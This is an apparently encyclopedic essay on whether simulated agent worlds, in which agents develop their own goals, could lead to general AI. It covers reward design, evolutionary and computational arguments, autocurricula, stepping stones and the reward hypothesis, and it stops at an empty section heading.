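# Simulated worlds in which agents develop their own goals, as a path to general AI

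## The proposal and the terms it needs

Most artificial intelligence research starts from a task. Researchers decide what a system should do, write a score for doing it, and train the system until the score is high. Or they train a model on a very large body of human text and then teach it to follow instructions. A smaller group of researchers proposes instead to build a rich simulated world, put learning agents into it, and leave it running for a long time so that the agents develop both their abilities and their goals inside it. An agent is any system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them, and an agent world is a simulated environment in which one or more agents act over a long period. These researchers hope that such a world could eventually produce general intelligence, roughly the ability to handle the range of problems that people handle, without anyone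 specifying what the agents should become good at.

The motive for the proposal comes from evolution. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the observation that evolution is the only known process that has produced general intelligence, and evolution was not directed at any task. Human development is a more familiar precedent for agents that develop their own goals. The essay *Creating Complex Goals* points out that no newborn wants a doctorate or a following on Instagram, yet goals like these drive much of adult life. *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* (2021) puts the proposal in engineering terms, using the computer scientist Jeff Clune's idea of an AI-generating algorithm, a program that runs without outside intervention and, after a certain time, generates intelligence.

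AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, shows the limits of training on a fixed task. It beat the champion programs at chess, shogi and Go after starting with only the rules, but it had to start from scratch for each game. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) gives that limit as the reason for building XLand, a 3D world that holds billions of tasks. An agent can instead begin with abilities learned from human text, like the one described in Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025). That agent acts in 3D game worlds but runs on Gemini, the company's language model, so it could do much of what it does before it entered any of those worlds.

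XLand also shows that the two parts of the proposal are separable, because its agents developed general skills in a simulated world without developing their own goals. They learned general habits, such as moving objects around until something worked, but every game came with its own reward, and every player received its goal as a line of text, for example to be near the purple cube.

### A forager on a grid

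The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, and a very small world is enough to explain it. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated a forager on a six-by-six grid that barriers divide into four rooms. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and neither moves during the forager's life. The forager can step north, south, east or west, and it can eat or drink. Eating relieves hunger for one step. After the forager drinks, thirst has a one-in-ten chance of returning at each step. The forager cannot eat while thirsty, so it has to travel between the food and the water to keep eating.

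The forager is the agent. The grid, with its food, water and rule about thirst, is the environment. At each step the forager observes where it is and whether it is hungry or thirsty. Its policy is the rule that turns this observation into an action. In larger systems the policy is usually a neural network. A reward is a number the agent receives after each step. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions followed by more reward become more likely.

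This forager learns by keeping a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward after taking action a in situation s. Mostly the forager takes the action with the highest entry, and now and then it takes a random one. After each step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum runs over every action b available there. α sets the size of the correction, and γ, which was 0.99 in this experiment, makes later reward count slightly less than immediate reward.

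The last term passes value backwards. Suppose only eating earns a reward. At first, only the entry for eating while not thirsty rises. Then the entry for stepping onto the food square rises, because eating, one step later, now has a higher value. The increase spreads back along the route until drinking in the far corner also has a high value, which makes drinking a sub-goal even though it earns no reward itself. A meal six steps after a drink contributes 0.99⁶, or about 0.94, of its reward to the value of drinking.

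Given unlimited time, this kind of learning settles on the best policy. A lifetime of 75,000 steps is another matter. Singh and colleagues judged each forager by a measure they called fitness, one point for every step without hunger and nothing for water, and they searched 3,240 reward functions for the one whose foragers scored highest. A reward that paid for eating and did nothing else performed very poorly. The authors presume that, without any negative rewards, the forager had less to push it into exploring. The winning function took account of thirst as well:

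| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Because a meal lasts only one step, the forager spends nearly all its life in the upper row. The gap of 0.04 in that row works as a penalty for thirst, and fitness was quite sensitive to its size. Some other functions rewarded being free of thirst so highly that the foragers drank enough but ate too seldom.

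So the reward an agent learns from need not be what its designer cares about. Singh, Lewis and colleagues note in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the source and meaning of reward are irrelevant to the theory and its algorithms. The update is the same whoever or whatever supplies the reward r, so the learning rule doesn't indicate where r came from.

### Four sources of goals

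Someone watching a forager walk between food and water cannot tell why it does so. The goal could have come from any of four sources, and whose goal it is depends on which one.

The most common source of goals is a designed reward. The designer rewards the forager for eating, and drinking follows as a sub-goal. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, describes reinforcement learning this way, as learning to maximise a reward set by the person training the model. A reward for achieving something in the world is called extrinsic. *Avalon* (2022) applies the idea to a large set of computer-generated survival worlds. Its reward is the change in the player's energy at each step, and only eating raises energy, so finding food becomes the implicit goal of every level. The agent's route and sub-goals are its own in a modest sense, because nobody wrote them down and a different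 world would have produced others, but the designer chose the goal they serve. The search over 3,240 reward functions still relied on people, since a program found the reward but people wrote the fitness measure.

Suppose instead that the grid gives no reward. The experiments in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) use such a world, an 11-by-11 grid with no reward function. The designer now writes a rule by which the forager picks its own targets, such as heading for the square where its predictions fail most often or practising whatever it has lately been getting better at. A score computed from the agent's own learning or influence is an intrinsic reward, and researchers call an agent autotelic if it generates, selects and practises its own goals. Such a forager may still end up at the food. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation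 to occupy action-state path space* (2022) compares an agent whose only motive is to keep ranging over possible actions and situations with one that earns reward for surviving, in a four-room grid where food restores energy. The ranging agent eats only so that it can keep ranging. It picks its own target at each moment, and its choice may surprise the designer, but the designer wrote the rule behind that choice.

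The line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is not firm. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues put food in boxes and, in one version, supplied none for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function they found still rewarded opening boxes. Foragers that had spent half their lives opening empty boxes were ready to eat as soon as food appeared, while foragers rewarded only for eating still had to learn to open them. The box-opening looks like play, but the search selected a reward for it because it later improved fitness. In their longer paper, Singh and colleagues conclude that no computational feature sharply separates the two kinds of reward, and that they differ by degree in how directly the rewarded behaviour affects evolutionary success.

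Survival and reproduction can shape agents' goals without any reward. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) states, "There is no reward: either the organism lives or it dies." In the paper's simplest world, an organism is a small neural network that must keep a pole balanced. It dies if the pole tips too far, and organisms copy themselves with random changes to the network. On the forager's grid, the equivalent would be a rule that starving foragers leave no copies. After enough generations, the remaining foragers would be ones that visit both food and water, though no one programmed them to want either. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* likewise states that in open-ended evolution generally, the goal function is not defined anywhere and emerges from the survival and reproduction of replicators.

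These goals have the best claim to be undesigned, but the claim has limits. The designer still decides what kills an agent and what counts as a copy. And a forager that cannot learn inherits its pull towards water, so the goal belongs more to the lineage than to the animal. One could also say that such a forager has no goal, only behaviour that looks goal-directed. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) finds a similar regress in biology, where theories of motivation ultimately rely on evolution to explain where an animal's drives come from.

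The remaining source of goals is human text. In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, the model learns to predict a large body of mostly human writing. If such a model controls the forager and is given a description of the grid in words, the forager will probably walk to the water when thirsty on its first day, even with no reward from the grid, because thirsty people drink in the writing the model learned from. The goal then comes from human writing rather than from the grid or its designer, and is the agent's own only in the way a habit copied from someone else is. This complicates any report of agents finding their own goals. Begeek's *Des agents IA découvrent seuls des stratégies* (2026) reports that MIT researchers left 13 AI agents on a virtual island for 30 hours without set goals, and that the agents began to play and afterwards did better at some practical tasks.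 If language models drive agents like these, human writing about islands may explain the play as much as the virtual island does.

Many systems mix the four sources of goals. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning* (2023) allows for this by covering agents that meet new tasks over a lifespan under "some intrinsic motivations or external guidance". For a mixed system, it is useful to ask which source supplied each goal.

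### Possible, necessary or best

Advocates of agent worlds make claims of quite different strength, sometimes in the same sentence. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) make three different claims in *Open-endedness* about the capacity of a process to keep producing new things indefinitely, for which other researchers have since offered formal definitions. They write that it could be "a path to AI, or the path to AI", and later that it could be a prerequisite for AI or at least a promising path to it.

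The weakest claim is that such worlds can produce general intelligence. The history of life counts in its favour, since life on Earth produced general intelligence once. But that happened across a whole planet over billions of years, and nobody knows how much of that a simulation can leave out. The claim is also hard to refute, because a defender can always say that a failed experiment used too small a world or too short a run.

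The claim that such worlds are necessary is much stronger, and evolution cannot establish it, because one known way of producing general intelligence does not rule out others. A single generally intelligent system built another way would refute the claim, so the rapid progress of language models bears most directly on it. A defender can reply that language models learn from human text, which was written by minds that evolved and grew up in a rich social world. This reply has some force, but it supports only the weaker claim that a rich world had to exist somewhere, and perhaps nobody needs to build a second one.

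Agent worlds could eventually produce general AI and still not be the best route, because another approach might cost less, work faster or be easier for people to steer. Stanley and colleagues give one reason to favour agent worlds. The brain has trillions of connections, but the process that produced it may be far simpler to describe, so engineers might find it easier to write that process than to design a brain directly. *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* raises the hope that an artificial-life world might improve as neural networks trained by backpropagation did, keeping the same overall algorithm from the 1980s onwards while its parts got better. Neither argument is enough without evidence that the worlds do improve.

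### From artificial life to 2026

An early form of the idea came from artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in computers. In the 1990s, its researchers built worlds such as Tierra, Avida, Polyworld and Geb, in which programs or simulated creatures competed and reproduced, hoping to set off an explosion of complexity. Geb met the highest standard in a statistical test for open-ended evolution. But Stanley and colleagues write that anyone watching these worlds could see they fell far short of nature, since creatures learned to chase each other or grow faster and little else of interest happened. Their 2017 essay widened the aim from building miniature Earths to finding a general algorithm that keeps producing new things in any domain.

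Others, including Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024), kept building simulated worlds. In *JaxLife*, they tried to re-create the evolution of intelligence with neural-network agents that must survive among programmable machines. They report rudimentary communication, agriculture and tool use.

By 2026 companies were pursuing related ideas. For example, the former DeepMind researcher David Silver launched Ineffable Intelligence to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. These ideas only partly overlap with agent worlds. In reinforcement learning as Kahn describes it, a person chooses the reward. And Sutton and Javed argue in the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the real world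 is massively more complex than any simulator.

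## Arguments from evolution and social competition

No agent world has yet produced general intelligence, so the case for building one rests mostly on argument. Much of that argument starts from the fact that natural selection produced human intelligence without aiming at it, and did so among animals that kept adapting to one another.

### Evolution as an existence proof

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break the evolutionary argument into steps. Put briefly, it runs:

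1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, human intelligence is not especially hard for evolution to produce.
3. Computers will soon be able to run as much evolutionary search as natural selection did on the way to humans.
4. So people will soon be able to evolve human-level intelligence on computers.

They also discuss a looser version, in which evolution's success shows only that the problem is manageable and engineers may solve it however they like. That version supports agent worlds no more than it supports language models.

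The first premise is secure, but the second does not follow from it. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who wonders how likely this is lives on a planet where it happened. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. Intelligence would not be guaranteed to evolve on a simulated Earth. If it requires extraordinary luck, researchers would have to simulate a vast number of planets to get one success.

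Philosophers disagree about how much we can infer here from our own existence, and Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of them learns that her room is among the first ten. Under the self-sampling assumption, she reasons as if she were picked at random from the people who exist. She was certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads but had only a 1 per cent chance if it landed tails, so she concludes that heads is 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that her existence is evidence for worlds with more people. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before she learns her room number, so the two factors cancel and heads and tails end up equally likely.

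Under the self-indication assumption, someone who began with even odds on whether intelligence evolves easily should become all but certain that it does, because there would then be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us. But the same assumption would override nearly any biological evidence to the contrary. It also requires anyone who gives any chance to there being infinitely many observers to become certain of it, which is a good reason to distrust the assumption. Under self-sampling alone, our existence isn't evidence either way, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere in the history of life.

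Some of the evidence comes from abilities that evolved more than once. The selection effect guarantees that observers will find every step towards their own intelligence among their ancestors, but not that they will find similar abilities in distant relatives. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a small wormlike creature with barely a nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories, visual signalling and tool use. Crows and elephants, whose lines split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, also became clever independently. A crow named Betty, with no training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a food bucket out of a tube.

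This reply is only partial. An octopus brain may work in a way that evolution could never have extended to human-level intelligence, much as a chess program cannot be extended into a general intelligence. All these animals also inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and neurons evolved only once, so their origin may have been improbable. And only humans have advanced from crow-level to human-level intelligence, which may be because the step is hard or because the first species to make it prevents others from doing so.

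The timing of evolution helps limit how much luck could have been involved. A step is hard if its expected waiting time is longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. If intelligence needs n hard steps in order, the chance of finishing them within a time t grows roughly as tⁿ. Earth has used about 4.4 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years, or four fifths. Among planets that finish in time, the share that finish as early as Earth did is therefore 0.8ⁿ. With seven hard steps that is 21 per cent, the figure Shulman and Bostrom report from the economist Robin Hanson. With a hundred it would be about two in ten billion. So our ancestors may have got through a handful of improbable steps by luck, but hardly hundreds. Under this model, it is also unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since our line split from the chimpanzees'. However,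 if intelligence usually evolved quickly, it would be odd that it took so long on Earth.

The second premise is therefore strongest from the first nervous systems onwards. This suits agent worlds, which usually start with neural networks and so skip the earlier period, where the role of luck would be hardest to detect. Skipping it is safe only if artificial neurons have every important feature of real ones.

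### The cost of repeating evolution

The third premise depends on computing power. The usual estimate comes from a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) calls the landmark forecast of its period. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy. According to a 2023 review by Ahuja and Schmidt, the report used six biological frameworks, one of them based on evolution.

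Cotra's formula, which Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes, multiplies the time since neurons first appeared by the computation going on in all nervous systems at a typical moment. The time is about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. For the computation, Cotra took the typical animal to be as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 operations a second, and assumed that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. That gives:

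10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations a second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations

Leaving out larger animals matters less than one might expect. Seven billion human brains, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, together perform slightly fewer operations than the worms, and humans have numbered in the billions for only a tiny fraction of that history.

Using a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, Our World in Data reported on 2 December 2026 that the largest estimate for any AI model was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The figure of 10⁴¹ is about 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion, times larger. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, closing the gap would take log(10¹⁴) ÷ log(5), or about 20 years, until the mid-2040s.

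Errors in the GPT-6 Astra estimate hardly matter. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives an error of up to 31-fold either way for the least certain entries, which moves the date by about two years. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no figure, so a larger run may already exist.

The growth rate matters much more, because it cannot last. Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year. After 20 years at that rate, a run that costs 1,000 dollars today would cost about 76 trillion dollars, more than half of what the world economy produces in a year. Longer training runs supplied about a third of past growth, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. The leading companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI argues that once that share is large, their growth will depend more directly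 on total chip production. New capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate closing the gap would take 35 years instead of 20. With a fixed budget, growth would come only from better chips, which are improving by 49 per cent a year, and closing the gap would take about 80 years.

In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom made a similar estimate with more neurons and a choice of neuron models. The top of their range was about ten trillion times the bottom. They concluded that even a century of Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, would not be enough to simulate evolution directly. Computing power has since grown faster than they assumed, mainly because companies have spent much more on it.

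A defender can reply that a designed simulation need not repeat everything evolution did. Evolution spent much of its effort on contests between parasites and immune systems, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Intelligence was often not worth its cost in energy and slow growth, so selection for it was weak. Researchers could use smaller populations, discard bad mutations early and reward problem-solving directly. Shulman and Bostrom agree that this would save a great deal, but they cannot tell whether it would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Applied to Cotra's figure, those guesses lead to very different conclusions:

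| Assumption | Operations needed | Years at 5× a year | Years at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment costs 1,000 times as much as the brains | 10⁴⁴ | 24 | 43 |
| Cotra's figure as it stands | 10⁴¹ | 20 | 35 |
| Saving of 5 orders of magnitude | 10³⁶ | 13 | 23 |
| Saving of 10 orders of magnitude | 10³¹ | 6 | 10 |
| Saving of 25 orders of magnitude | 10¹⁶ | 0 | 0 |

A home graphics card can perform the 10¹⁶ operations in the bottom row in minutes, and researchers have run far larger evolutionary experiments without producing general intelligence. So either the saving is much smaller, or achieving it requires knowing which parts of evolution to leave out, which nobody knows.

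The top row reflects Sempere's objection that Cotra counted only the computation inside nervous systems, whereas a simulation must also compute the environment. Giving the environment as much computation as the brains in it would only double the total, and would provide about 20 billion operations a second for each square metre of an Earth-sized world. That might be plenty for terrain, weather and moving bodies, but it is only 10,000 operations a second per worm to simulate everything the worm touches and eats. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best world for evolving intelligence would copy nature closely, and they suggest that an abstract one might work better. Simulating a world accurately down to the smallest particles would take an infeasible amount of computation. Letting robots evolve in the real world would avoid that computation but might take millions of years.

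By Cotra's count, the nervous systems on Earth perform as much computation in about a minute and a half as GPT-6 Astra's entire training took. Yet models of this kind can write programs and hold a conversation, so evolution evidently used far more computation than such abilities require. But GPT-6 Astra reduced the computation it needed by learning from human text, and an agent world that starts without such text would have to reduce it some other way. Gains from better algorithms may not carry over either. Astral Codex Ten reports that training has become about three times more efficient each year, where Cotra had expected about 30 per cent, but nobody has shown that simulated evolution improves at anything like that rate.

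### Learning the parts that people design

Few researchers propose to repeat evolution in full. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) instead proposes to automate the work that AI researchers now do by hand. The proposal is based on a trend in machine learning, where hand-designed solutions tend to give way to learned ones. In computer vision, for example, researchers wrote filters to pick out edges and corners until neural networks that learned their own filters did better. People still design the networks, their learning rules and their training tasks. If the trend continues, learned versions will overtake these too, and a program that learned all three, which Clune calls an AI-generating algorithm, could produce general AI. Clune contrasts this with the "manual AI approach", in which researchers look for the pieces of intelligence one by one and leave others to combine them.

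The proposal has three parts, which Clune calls pillars. The first is to search for architectures, meaning the structure of the agent's brain. For the forager, this search might replace its table of estimates with a network. The second is to search for the learning algorithm, so that a program rather than a person would write the rule that corrects the forager's estimates. The third is to generate effective learning environments, which for the forager would mean a stream of new grids, each hard enough for it to learn something. Agent worlds mainly serve the third pillar, though a world in which brains and learning rules also evolve would cover all three.

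One difficulty is that this kind of search takes a lot of computation. To test each learning rule, the program has to let an agent learn with it, perhaps for a whole lifetime. Finding the forager's reward function took at least 243 million steps, counting just one lifetime for each candidate, and Clune's proposal would search over far more than rewards.

The trend may also not extend as far as the argument requires. Language models support its first half, since they learned their knowledge. But people designed the transformer, the type of network that most of them use, and chose the rule that trains it. They also used existing text instead of a generated environment. This combination produced a lot of progress without automating any of the three pillars. *AI-GAs* itself argues that either the manual approach or the automated one could reach general AI first, and that both are worth pursuing.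 And if language models learn to design their own successors, they could automate much of the same work without any simulated world.

Automated design still needs a goal, because the outer search has to rank some agents above others. That goal comes either from tasks set by a designer or from selection for survival.

### Other agents as a source of problems

Clune's third pillar needs a supply of good problems, and writing them by hand is slow. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, call this the "problem problem". They imagine someone playing alone on a 19-by-19 grid, placing black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and a learner who has found it has nothing more to learn from the game. But if a second player is given white stones and the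 right to capture, the two can play Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

Leibo and colleagues argue that an agent alone in a fixed world will eventually learn everything useful it can teach. If other agents are learning there too, the world keeps changing, because each agent's solution creates a new problem for the others. A population of learners could therefore keep setting itself new challenges without a designer. They call such a sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. They hypothesize that this "sometimes" happens, and they expect the challenges to grow more complex only under certain conditions.

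Those conditions matter, because a new challenge need not be a harder one. Rock-paper-scissors shows this exactly. Take a large population in which each player always makes the same move, and let r, p and s be the shares that play rock, paper and scissors. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, so the average scores are:

- rock: s − p
- paper: r − s
- scissors: p − r

If each share grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its score, the three rates add up to zero, so the product of the shares, r × p × s, never changes. A population that starts with half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors has a product of 1/32. Equal shares would give 1/27, so the population can never settle at equal shares. No move can die out either, because that would make the product zero. The population therefore cycles forever, with paper spreading because rock is common, then scissors, then rock again. Players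 keep meeting a different mix of opponents, but none of them become more skilled.

The standard remedy is to train each learner against all past opponents as well as the current ones. In rock-paper-scissors, the learner's play then approaches an even mix of the three moves, which no opponent can exploit, so opponents stop posing new problems. Other agents can therefore provide new problems only while the game has something left to discover, which in Go is a very long time. Even so, mastering Go did not help AlphaZero learn chess.

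Arms races can also continue for a very long time without producing general abilities. Parasites and immune systems have been adapting to each other for hundreds of millions of years, and Shulman and Bostrom count that effort as wasted for the purpose of producing intelligence. The chases in the artificial-life worlds of the 1990s stayed just as narrow. Agents can do better in a richer setting. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), teams playing hide-and-seek found strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had taught them.

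Competition seems to produce broad ability when that is the easiest way to get ahead. If running faster is easier, animals will evolve to run faster instead. Human social life may have favored broad ability. Someone who could persuade allies, keep track of promises and detect lies had an advantage in many situations, which gave everyone else a reason to get better at the same things. This is a plausible account of human intelligence, but octopuses live mostly alone, so a rich social life cannot be necessary for their level of intelligence. They do, however, have predators and prey that adapt to them.

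An autocurriculum changes an agent's tasks more than its goals. In Go, and in most experiments of this kind, a designer sets the reward for winning, and rivals then shape the sub-goals, such as blocking a doorway or capturing a corner. Other agents could supply the main goals only if something other than a fixed score determined which agents survived.

### Stepping stones

In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that pursuing a fixed objective can stop a search from reaching ambitious results. The search keeps whatever scores closest to the objective. The steps that lead to an ambitious result often look nothing like it, so they score badly and the search discards them. Stanley and Lehman conclude that anyone who wants something as ambitious as general intelligence should stop measuring progress towards it and instead collect things that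 are new and interesting.

Suppose the forager is against a wall, with food on the other side and the only doorway at the far end of the room. If a program keeps only changes that bring the forager closer to the food, the forager will stay where it is, because every route to the doorway first takes it further from the food. A search that rewards visiting new places will eventually find the doorway. Random steps will also find it in a small room, but almost certainly not in a large world.

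Similar cases have occurred in technology and evolution. Early computers depended on vacuum tubes, but the engineers who developed the tubes were not trying to build computers. Someone breeding animals for intelligence would have had little reason to choose the common ancestor of humans and octopuses.

But such examples are chosen in hindsight and leave out plans that worked, such as the Apollo programme, which set a fixed objective and reached the Moon within the decade. Stanley and Lehman accept that objectives work when the steps are already clear, so the disagreement is over whether general AI is that kind of target. Searching without an objective is also difficult, because there are vastly more new things than useful ones. In a large world, a search for novelty can produce trivial variations forever unless it has some measure of what is interesting.

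Language models can support either side. Training them on a fixed objective, predicting the next piece of text, has produced broad abilities, which is hard to reconcile with a general warning against objectives. But predicting text does not look much like a test of intelligence, and "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation. A defender of stepping stones could say that the field found the method while looking for something else. If so, the warning may apply better to how a research community should choose its projects than to how an agent should learn.

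The stepping-stone argument also conflicts with the reply about computation. Shulman and Bostrom expect researchers to be more efficient than evolution partly by selecting directly for intelligence, for example with a smooth series of ever harder intelligence tests. If Stanley and Lehman are right, such tests would discard creatures whose descendants might have become intelligent. Smaller populations and faster removal of lethal mutations would still reduce the computation needed. But anyone who accepts the stepping-stone argument cannot count on the reduction from selecting directly for intelligence, and should expect a total closer to Cotra's original figure.

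## Can goals be given to an agent, or must they develop?

Every agent world needs a standard of success, such as a score, a rule for choosing targets or survival. Researchers disagree about how much of this standard a designer can supply. Some think one well-chosen reward is enough. Others think agents will stay narrow unless they invent their own goals. Still others think only something with a self-maintaining body can have goals. Meanwhile, companies that build language models mostly give their systems written instructions.

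### A designed reward

The case for a designed reward starts from the reward hypothesis, which Sutton proposed in 2004. According to this hypothesis, everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. If that is true, reinforcement learning can in principle handle any goal, and the designer only has to choose the right reward.

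Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when it is true. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles between histories. A reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can express such a ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions. Four come from the standard theory of rational choice:

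- Completeness: the ranking compares any two options, even if only to rate them equal.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth condition concerns time. Putting the same step t in front of two histories must multiply the difference in value between them by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. When all five hold, the value u of a history that starts with step t and continues with h is

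u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

This has the same form as the forager's learning rule.

The formula also makes it easy to find goals that such a reward cannot express. Suppose a meal and a drink are equally good on their own, but the designer wants the forager to alternate between them, so eating and then drinking should beat eating twice. The formula gives r(eat) + γ(eat) u(drink) for the first and r(eat) + γ(eat) u(eat) for the second, and these are equal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already proved that there are tasks that no reward of this type can express. This case is easy to fix if the forager can observe what it last consumed, because the reward for eating can then depend on that.

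Other cases are harder to repair. A designer might want the forager to eat as much as possible, as long as it is thirsty at most a tenth of the time. Hard limits like this can violate independence and continuity, because no amount of food makes up for breaking the limit. Completeness fails when someone has no view about how to trade one value against another, and Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise concludes that a reward function can encode only goals that are comparable and commensurable. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) argues that agents should therefore have several rewards instead of one.

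The theorem applies equally to an agent's own preferences and a designer's preferences for the agent, so it cannot settle where goals should come from. It also does not show that pursuing a reward makes an agent intelligent. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that separate hypothesis in *Reward is enough*. They argue that a squirrel that only minimises hunger still needs to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places and mislead other squirrels about them. The reward does not have to be sensible. An agent that earned a point for every round pebble it collected might have to study tides, invent tools, persuade people to help, or even set up a company. In their view, the variety of abilities an agent needs comes from the world, and many different rewards would produce similar abilities.

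Part of this is true almost by definition, since an agent that maximises a reward must have whatever abilities the reward requires. Herbert Roitblat, replying in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the thesis so vague as to be nearly meaningless and complained that the paper repeats it without specific evidence. The claim that agents will acquire these abilities through trial and error could turn out to be false. Silver and colleagues present it as a conjecture and don't guarantee how much experience it would take. Their best example, AlphaZero, learned openings, tactics and endgames from a reward that came only at the end of each game, but it did so in the very small world of a board game.

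The forager did badly when it was rewarded only for eating, which is a reason to doubt that the choice of reward matters so little. Satinder Singh worked on both the forager and *Reward is enough*, which allows the agent's internal reward to differ from the designer's goal. But a person or a search process then has to find that internal reward. McGill University's lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a safer title because it does not require the goal to be a reward.

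By 2025 the position had changed. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) concede that agents of AlphaZero's kind never moved from games with exact scores to messy real problems, and that training on human data produced much more general systems. They now want grounded rewards, meaning signals that measure an action's effects in the world. For example, a person who eats a cake and reports whether it was good gives a grounded reward, while an expert who judges the recipe only by reading it does not. An agent rewarded only by the expert's judgment will never find a recipe that the expert underrates.

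The world contains a huge number of such signals, so something must choose among them. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that turns a user's request into a reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's later feedback would correct the mixture. The agent would then learn its working reward, but the designer would still have decided that the reward should track user satisfaction. Silver's new company is attempting a purer version of learning from experience. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the company's investors, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that discovers all its knowledge through experience, without pretraining.

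### Subproblems under a given reward

Sutton's OaK architecture, short for "options and knowledge", keeps the reward fixed and lets the agent invent almost everything below it. An option is a way of behaving plus a rule for when to stop, such as walking until the doorway. *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton's abstract for a NeurIPS talk, describes a five-step cycle. The agent constructs a feature of its situation, such as being at the water, and sets itself the subtask of achieving it. It then learns an option that does this, learns to predict the option's results, and plans with those predictions. According to The Tech (2026), Sutton told an MIT audience that the world is too complex for people to engineer such abstractions in advance.

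Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the technical basis. While the agent works on a subtask, it still collects the original reward, and it receives a bonus for stopping where feature i is strong:

bonus = (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ) xᵢ(s)

Here xᵢ(s) is the strength of the feature in situation s, wᵢ is the amount the feature currently adds to the estimated value, and w̄ᵢ is one of the highest amounts it has ever added. The agent therefore practises reaching things that are sometimes valuable, so that it is ready to reach them when they become valuable.

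They illustrate this with two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent earns one point for reaching a goal in the far room, but loses a point for every step it takes in a field between the start and the doorway. If its subtask is only to reach the doorway as fast as possible, it learns to cross the field. If the subtask keeps the original reward, it learns to walk around the field, and the whole route is worth 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.84. Planning with this detour was much faster than planning one step at a time, but planning with the route through the field was slower.

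This result favours subgoals that serve a given reward, but the test measured success at the task that the reward defined, so it is weak evidence about agents that should be ready for tasks nobody has thought of yet. Hu (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, reports that Sutton wants the agent to define all of its own subproblems, but admits that nobody can build the full OaK architecture yet.

### Goals that agents choose for themselves

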